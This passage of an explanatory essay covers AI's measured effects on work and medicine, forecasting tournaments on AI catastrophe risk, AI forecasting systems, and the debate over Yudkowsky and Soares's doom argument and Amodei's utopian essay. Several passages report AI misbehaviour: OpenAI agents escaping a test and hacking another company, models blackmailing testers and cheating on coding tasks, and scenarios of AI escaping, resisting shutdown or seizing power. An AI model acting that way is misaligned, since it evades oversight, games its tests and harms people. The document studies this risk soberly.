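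Both experiments used tools that are now badly out of date, so neither figure measures the effect of AI on software work in 2026. The mistaken belief still shows that enthusiastic users can't reliably measure their own gains, any more than worried people can reliably measure their risks.

Faster work on single tasks has not yet produced a clear gain for whole economies. The OECD estimates that the AI adopted so far could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, but says these potential gains have not fully appeared in economic data. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may just wait longer for someone to approve it. De Lima and colleagues found that companies thought only 46% of the AI projects they had launched in the past year were on track to pay for themselves within 12 months.

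AI has brought medicine at least one large, well-measured gain. In a Swedish trial, Veronica Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read with AI or by two radiologists in the usual way. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because some would never have caused harm. A new drug that AI helped to design is further from benefiting anyone, because it must first be shown to work in patients.

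In a 2020 contest whose entrants didn't know the answers, the AI program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. Researchers can now look up a predicted shape that might once have taken months to work out. Predictions that such work might lead to cures deserve the same caution as predictions of mass unemployment, because those cures don't exist yet.

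Only 13% thought AI had a big chance of creating large numbers of new jobs. Goldman estimates that it has created 319,000 in construction, but nobody knows how many will last once the data centres are finished.

### What would settle each fear

| Fear | Evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI agents have broken into companies' systems, and British and American agencies report more AI-assisted attacks since autumn 2026; the effect on total damage is unclear | Yearly counts of losses and disruption that use the same definitions, now that both attackers and defenders have capable AI |
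| Fewer jobs overall | Low US unemployment, and a small drag on hiring by Goldman's estimate | Employment over many years of heavy use at work, with comparisons between similar regions or industries that adopted AI at different times |
| Fewer openings for young workers | A 19% employment gap in payroll records, but no jump in graduate unemployment | Whether the gap keeps growing in national data and among people with the same education |
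| Losing the ability to decide | Worse results on particular tasks when AI help ended, in one experiment and one before-and-after comparison | Experiments that follow people for years and test their everyday judgement without AI |
| More inequality | Larger gains for novices who have jobs, but weaker hiring of beginners and a growing gap between large and small companies | Income and wealth records linked to AI use, including people whom companies never hired |

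## Forecasting tournaments: what skilled forecasters expect and how they have scored

Existing records can't show whether AI will cause human extinction, but researchers can ask people with a record of accurate forecasts how likely they think it is, then check the same people's accuracy on questions that are resolved sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the best-known attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, whose work gave superforecasters their name, was one of the researchers behind it.

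### Three per cent against 0.38%

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats to humanity. Everyone began by forecasting alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. In the third stage they merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each merged team saw another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

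The organisers wanted to reward both accuracy and persuasion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that they promised to pay prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030 after those dates. Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so for later dates the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored best. The organisers also offered prizes for well-argued written explanations.

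Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. A catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
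| Human extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both are far below "likely", the word that 27% of American voters accepted in one 2026 poll. But even the superforecasters' 0.38%, about 1 in 260, is a high probability for the death of nearly everyone.

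The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They also thought AI deserved more attention than it was getting. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI.

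In their written arguments, participants who gave low probabilities tended to focus on practical difficulties. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that killing them would take resources and gain an AI system little, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that AI might use engineered diseases or attack supply chains, might act first to stop people from switching it off, and would need to succeed only once.

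Some of the superforecasters' optimism came from doubting that very capable AI would arrive soon. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the figures cover only people who answered this later survey, which asked about extinction from any cause. Someone who has become more confident since 2022 that AGI is coming therefore has a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure, but only to about 1%.

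The experts were not a random sample of people who understand AI, and those willing to spend months debating the end of the world may differ from their colleagues in how seriously they take the threat. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

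### Why so few changed their minds

The two sides hardly moved closer in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money for good arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. They say it would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. In support, they report that the participants most convinced of the risk from AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

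The first finding could reflect careful reasoning. A person might consistently believe that AI will do little harm until it is much more powerful than people, and enormous harm after that. She would then give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and frightening ones for 2100 without being biased. The second finding is hard to explain as careful reasoning.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One said he often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of his own argument. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated disagreements in written comments and had wanted to set up calls.

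Reciprocal scoring gave the sceptics some support. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, though that group had only five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters beat the experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come from knowing one another's opinions.

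### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

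The sceptics began with a median probability of 0.10% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group with 25%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The arguments accounted for little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement.

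Much of the work went into finding *cruxes*, which were questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. There is a limit to how much anyone can expect a crux to change her mind. Her present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring result, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Without it, her estimate would rise to 29.7%:

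0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

A sceptic who starts at 1% might have a crux that would raise his estimate to 3.4% if it came true and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. These are good cruxes by the project's standards, but the two people would still be far apart whatever the answers were.

One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar testing group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned participants would worry somewhat less if models improved for years without one. Yet the institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test in 2026 and hacked another company are the kind of evidence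 the sceptics wanted, although escaping a test is easier than surviving attempts to shut them down.

Near-term economic effects were poor cruxes, so even if unemployment data confirmed the public's expectations about jobs, neither group would change its views on extinction much.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics thought there was a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

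The two groups based their forecasts on different past cases. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. These comparisons supply base rates that point in opposite directions. Neither settles much, because humans design AI, while large mammals did not design humans, and past slow change doesn't guarantee that future change will be slow.

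Some of the sceptics wanted the same precautions as the concerned participants. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. The 22 participants were hand-picked, and staff at the project's funder helped find the concerned ones, so the medians are weak evidence of what forecasters or experts in general believe. The project is better evidence that intelligent people can work hard, understand each other and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

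### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, events had answered 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the standard of a gold medal in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Using the squared-gap formula, their Brier scores on this question are

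(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters

(0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 for the experts

An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two scores look almost equally bad, even though the experts had thought the event nearly four times as likely, because the Brier score is not very sensitive to differences among low probabilities. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, and both scores would have looked excellent.

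Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on three written tests. The table shows the probability they gave to the results that the models achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
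| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four events were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvements in language models produced all of them, so this is closer to one large surprise than to four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier surprise. In an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on such tests. The machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

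They overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured a small fraction of what either group expected. So these forecasters don't generally underrate new technology. The experts, who had done better on AI, were further off than the superforecasters on both climate questions.

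Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This gap is a good reason to prefer skilled forecasters' numbers on questions with a date and a measurable answer.

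Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

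The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the most and least accurate participants gave similar probabilities of disaster by 2100, both for AI and for the other risks.

The superforecasters' record therefore gives little reason to choose 0.38% over 3%. The experts' better forecasts of AI test results don't favour 3% either, since a person can foresee that models will be good at mathematics and be wrong about whether they will kill anyone. The result also doesn't prove that skill is useless in the long run. Nearly everyone in the tournament was skilled, which makes any relationship harder to detect, and the scores are a noisy measure of judgement about AI because they depend partly on unrelated questions, such as the price of hydrogen.

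More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### The public expects less of everything

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts about every month. According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* adds that the panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public participants had taken part in earlier studies and were unusually engaged, so the researchers weight their answers to resemble the US population.

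The table combines surveys from April to June 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute reported, including in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
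| Median probability of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

A major harm event was one in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The public is more pessimistic about AI overall than either of the other groups, yet it expects slower progress and considers such an event about half as likely as they do.

The answers are compatible because overall impact includes benefits as well as the risk of disaster. Fifty deaths is a low threshold. Road traffic kills more people than that every day, and most people still think the country is better off with vehicles. A superforecaster can think it likely that an AI error will one day bring down part of a power grid, killing 50 people, and still expect new medicines to save far more.

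The public may also be pessimistic because it expects fewer benefits. If AI improves slowly, it will cure fewer diseases and do less of people's work. Someone who expects AI to do a little harm and even less good should answer that its impact will be negative.

On non-lethal harms, the public and experts differed more about decision-making than about personal relationships. Among the public, 39% expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions and 36.9% expected it to make them better, while 58.3% of experts expected improvement. On relationships, 66.7% of the public and 68.4% of experts thought people would become worse at forming meaningful ones, though neither group has special expertise on the subject. Superforecasters were less worried, at 50.9%.

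A simpler possibility is that many members of the public didn't notice how low the threshold was. The phrase "harm event" may bring to mind something much worse than an accident with 50 deaths. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of respondents how many accidents of that size happen in a typical year before asking for a probability.

The panel's public participants were also more positive about AI than US adults in Pew's similar comparison, only 17% of whom were positive. Pew's experts (56%) nearly matched the panel's. The wording and dates differed, but volunteers for forecasting studies may well like AI more than the general public does. The gap between experts and the public is therefore probably wider than it is in the panel, at least on overall impact.

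Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but they now often expect faster AI progress than experts do. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their estimate of how important AI would be by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Superforecasters evidently change their minds in response to events, even if the tournament's arguments had little effect on them.

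The panel's experts were between the optimists and the pessimists on jobs. In the first surveys, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. If that is right, there will be more office jobs in 2030 than in 2025, but AI will have left many people without office jobs they would otherwise have had.

### What rapid progress would change

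In its survey about harm events, the institute also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. People answered first assuming slow AI progress by 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and then assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's answers follow.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
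|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panellists on all sides thought faster progress was more dangerous because it would give governments and society less time to adapt. Some who gave lower risk estimates expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity could die.

Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and considers only these two futures. If she thinks them equally likely, her probability of catastrophe is 6%. If she becomes 90% sure of rapid progress, it is

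0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

A forecast of slow or rapid progress can therefore considerably affect how worried she should be. But to get far above 10%, she would have to disagree with the panel about how dangerous capable AI is, as the concerned group did in 2023.

It is harder to say how likely the panel thought rapid progress was, because the organisers first misreported the result. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of that year, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

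A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of a vote isn't a probability. Two experts with very different beliefs about AI could both answer 23%. One might be certain that the rapid scenario won't happen but expect 23% of panellists to say it did. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panellist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect none to. The organisers accepted the objection and changed the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world best matches the rapid scenario.

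The earlier question used a vote because someone has to decide in 2030 which scenario came closest. A later question about AGI also used a vote, but experts gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is an ordinary probability. The median expert put it at 80% by 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050.

Critics also complained that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI could already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee. Panellists who expected less progress could still choose it as the nearest match, but the label may have led them to see considerable progress as the minimum. The 2% in the table is also not a forecast for a world where AI stops improving.

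Small details of wording matter in the panel's other questions too. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released, though many people would call it a restriction.

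The forecast for cybercrime losses should be easier to check. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI was on the slow path and $31 billion if it was on the rapid one. A high figure would fit the public's fear of hacking, although a single year's losses could rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Whose forecasts were too slow

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd reckons that when they said something would happen in six months, a person who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

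Todd had expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. AI scored 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic together would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The forecasts about mathematics were further off. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

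Todd chose the questions, and a different list might have led to a milder conclusion. He had argued in early 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so fast progress supports his case, though he openly acknowledges his own wrong forecasts. Many of his examples are about mathematics, programming and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on overall employment or output by now. His forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

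Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily mean worse outcomes. Solving an old mathematics problem harms nobody, and the same ability might help to design a drug. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress should therefore expect more benefits from AI as well as more dangers.

The surprises do affect pessimistic forecasts, through the panel's two scenarios. Anyone who trusts the experts' figures and now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their estimate from 2% towards 10%. How far to raise it is a matter of judgement, because the rapid scenario also requires AI to rival the best humans at physical work, and a programming test score is weak evidence of physical skill.

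### When the forecaster is an AI system

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, such a system is usually an ordinary model, like ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. A system from the company Cassi AI, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or outdated, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

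AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test made up of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The following February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Hindustan Times reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and that others came second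 and fifth.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. AI does especially well on these, since it can look up a lot of data and work out base rates quickly. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. These questions often require judgement about something that has never happened before. Cassi's system ranked slightly above superforecasters on these too, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

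Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took the test in 2024. Since then the AI systems have answered different questions, and the institute has had to adjust statistically for their difficulty. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that so many systems enter that one may eventually come out ahead by luck. The company has an obvious interest in its own product being better, but these are fair points. The institute itself says the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to test superforecasters again in the autumn of 2026.

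The market questions pose a further problem because entrants see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 entrants did worse than they would have done by copying that price. No entrant reliably did better, and neither did the superforecasters' median. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than copying the market price.

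The contests also have limits. *Telling the Future* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, now considers AI close to the best humans but compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. It adds that the systems, like people, are sometimes too confident and sometimes misuse probability. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The ForecastBench results support "equals" better than "beats", and even equality remains uncertain without a new test of superforecasters.

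Ordinary forecasting questions are about whether something will happen, usually within months. People who want to slow AI down need to know how much that would reduce the danger, which is a harder question. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the institute tested AI on *conditional* questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

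Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose a system forecasts that catastrophe is less likely if AI progress is slow. Slow progress might itself make people safer. Or progress might be most likely to be slow in worlds where governments are already careful, and that care might be what protects people. In that case, a law that only slowed AI might achieve little. The same doubt applies to the expert panel's table. To study whether AI can tell these cases apart, the institute's researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv*, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

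Like human forecasters, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution within months. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but the forecasts for the olympiad, the programming tests and the revenue figures were also too low. A system that bases its forecasts on how rarely such things have happened in the past will keep underestimating AI if progress continues to depart from that history.

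## Confident predictions of doom and of utopia

Skilled forecasters mostly give disaster a small probability and revise it as events unfold, but the best-known predictions about AI come from people who sound much surer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill us all. At the other extreme, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) AI curing most diseases within a decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI published a similarly hopeful essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in 2025. The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues told a month-by-month story of AI's near future in *AI 2027*, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted much slower change in *AI as Normal Technology*.

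None of these writers states in the text how probable the main outcome is. The table shows what else a reader would need in order to check the predictions.

| Work | What it predicts | By when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods kills everyone | No date | People build such an AI and survive |
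| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years | Starting when "powerful AI" arrives, possibly in 2026 | Ten years of powerful AI, with cancer and Alzheimer's still common |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Superintelligence arrives gradually and makes the world much richer | New insights from AI in 2026, useful robots in 2027, abundance in the 2030s | Robots still can't do useful work at the end of 2027 |
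| *AI 2027* | AI automates AI research, then takes over or narrowly stays under human control | 2027 for the research, 2030 for the worst ending | AI companies still depend on human programmers in 2030 |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did | Decades | AI replaces a large share of workers within a few years |

### The argument for doom

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, beginning with how companies make AI models. Engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and have a computer adjust each one slightly, over and over, until the model gives good answers. Nobody understands the finished weights well enough to predict from them how the model will behave in a new situation.

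Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Early humans who enjoyed sweet food were more likely to survive, because sweet food was full of energy. Once humans had the technology, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, a company that rewards a model for pleasing people may get a model with some other drive that led it to please people during training. With more power, the model might satisfy that drive in ways that have nothing to do with human welfare.

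Such an AI wouldn't have to hate people to harm them. Most people wish orangutans well, but humans still destroy their forests for the land. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the AI would win any conflict, because it could copy itself, think faster than people, and pay or blackmail them to act for it. They compare it to the chess program Stockfish, which will predictably beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves.

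The comparison with evolution has drawn the most criticism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that evolution can only select genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a model directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. (The three have a stake in the dispute, since critics accuse their own work of helping to destroy the world.)

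Rob Bensinger of MIRI answers this kind of objection in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says evolution only illustrates the point, and that today's models already show a mess of conflicting drives, which companies patch without understanding. A model carefully trained to behave may still misbehave when users switch to Portuguese. Barnett and colleagues are right that evolution is weak evidence about AI training. But the comparison to upbringing has a weakness too, because parents start with a child who already has a human brain and don't have to create one from random numbers.

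Barnett and colleagues' most serious objection is that nobody can test the theory. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, no observation of today's models can count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from current models, which have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail and flattery are human vices rather than signs of an alien mind. They compare suspecting friendly models of secretly having dangerous goals to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of trying to poison the office.

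Events since then have not settled this disagreement. Mother Jones treats the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents as an example of AI putting a good test score ahead of what its designers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that, but so would Barnett and colleagues, who listed cheating for a reward among the most plausible future risks, so the attack does little to show which side is right. It should still worry anyone who thought the cheating would stay inside the test.

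### Only one try

The next dispute is about whether people could learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp boundary between the two. They say AI will spend time at intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that people can notice and fix problems at those levels. They add that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way.

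Bensinger replies with the analogy of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but it eventually becomes large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's good behaviour before that day shows little about what he will do after it. Bensinger says slower progress is like driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

The comparison works only if the general is good at hiding his plans and judging when he can win. A less careful general would act too early and reveal his plans. AI agents have already misbehaved in ways people could detect, which suggests that some early warnings are likely. Whether companies would then stop, or fix the immediate fault and carry on, depends more on people than on AI.

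The book also tells the story of Sable, an AI that becomes much more capable when its makers run it on all their chips at once. Sable escapes, spreads a disease that causes cancer, and gains power as people come to depend on it for treatments. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* objects that the story conveniently includes the kind of sudden jump that the authors believe in and their critics doubt. Bensinger says that Sable stalls at around human level for much of the story, and that the authors based its jump on a real OpenAI model.

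Even if an AI wanted to take over, it might not succeed. A December 2025 review in Lawfare lists this among three questions the book leaves open. The other two are how hard it is to give AI good goals and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The Stockfish comparison assumes both sides start with the same pieces. A decent club player can beat Stockfish if Stockfish has only its king. An AI would start without armies or power stations, so its chances depend heavily on how much people hand over to it.

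### How sure the book can make a reader

Astral Codex Ten infers that MIRI's own probability of AI wiping out humanity is around 95% to 99%. Many people who reject that figure still consider the danger serious. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on Bensinger's reply, puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 40%. Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, says in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that current methods will *necessarily* fail, which is much harder.

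Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, is as pessimistic as the book's authors, but he writes that a non-expert who becomes that pessimistic from reading the book is probably making an error. He thinks no single book on a wild and controversial topic should make anyone extremely confident. His own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find them, which a reader hasn't done. The book can therefore justify taking the danger seriously, but even by Harms's standards it doesn't justify 95% confidence in doom.

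That may be enough to support the international ban on further AI progress that its authors want. Bensinger asks who would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. People who disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 95% could all refuse to board, though they might disagree about how much to pay for another way to travel.

### The argument for utopia

Amodei's essay is also about a hypothetical machine, which he calls "powerful AI." This model would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, could work alone for weeks, and could run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after it arrived if everything went right.

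He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity, because the same few scientists often make several of them and many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biologists could make up to a century of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and experiments often have to follow one another.

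Amodei derives from this a list of advances that includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan to 150. He thinks all of them could happen between about 2031 and 2036 if powerful AI comes early.

Some of the figures don't quite support the list. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that cuts of 95% or more are possible. After 100 years of that trend, the total fall would be

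1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. Reaching 95% would take about 148 years. AI would therefore have to do more than squeeze a century of ordinary progress into a decade.

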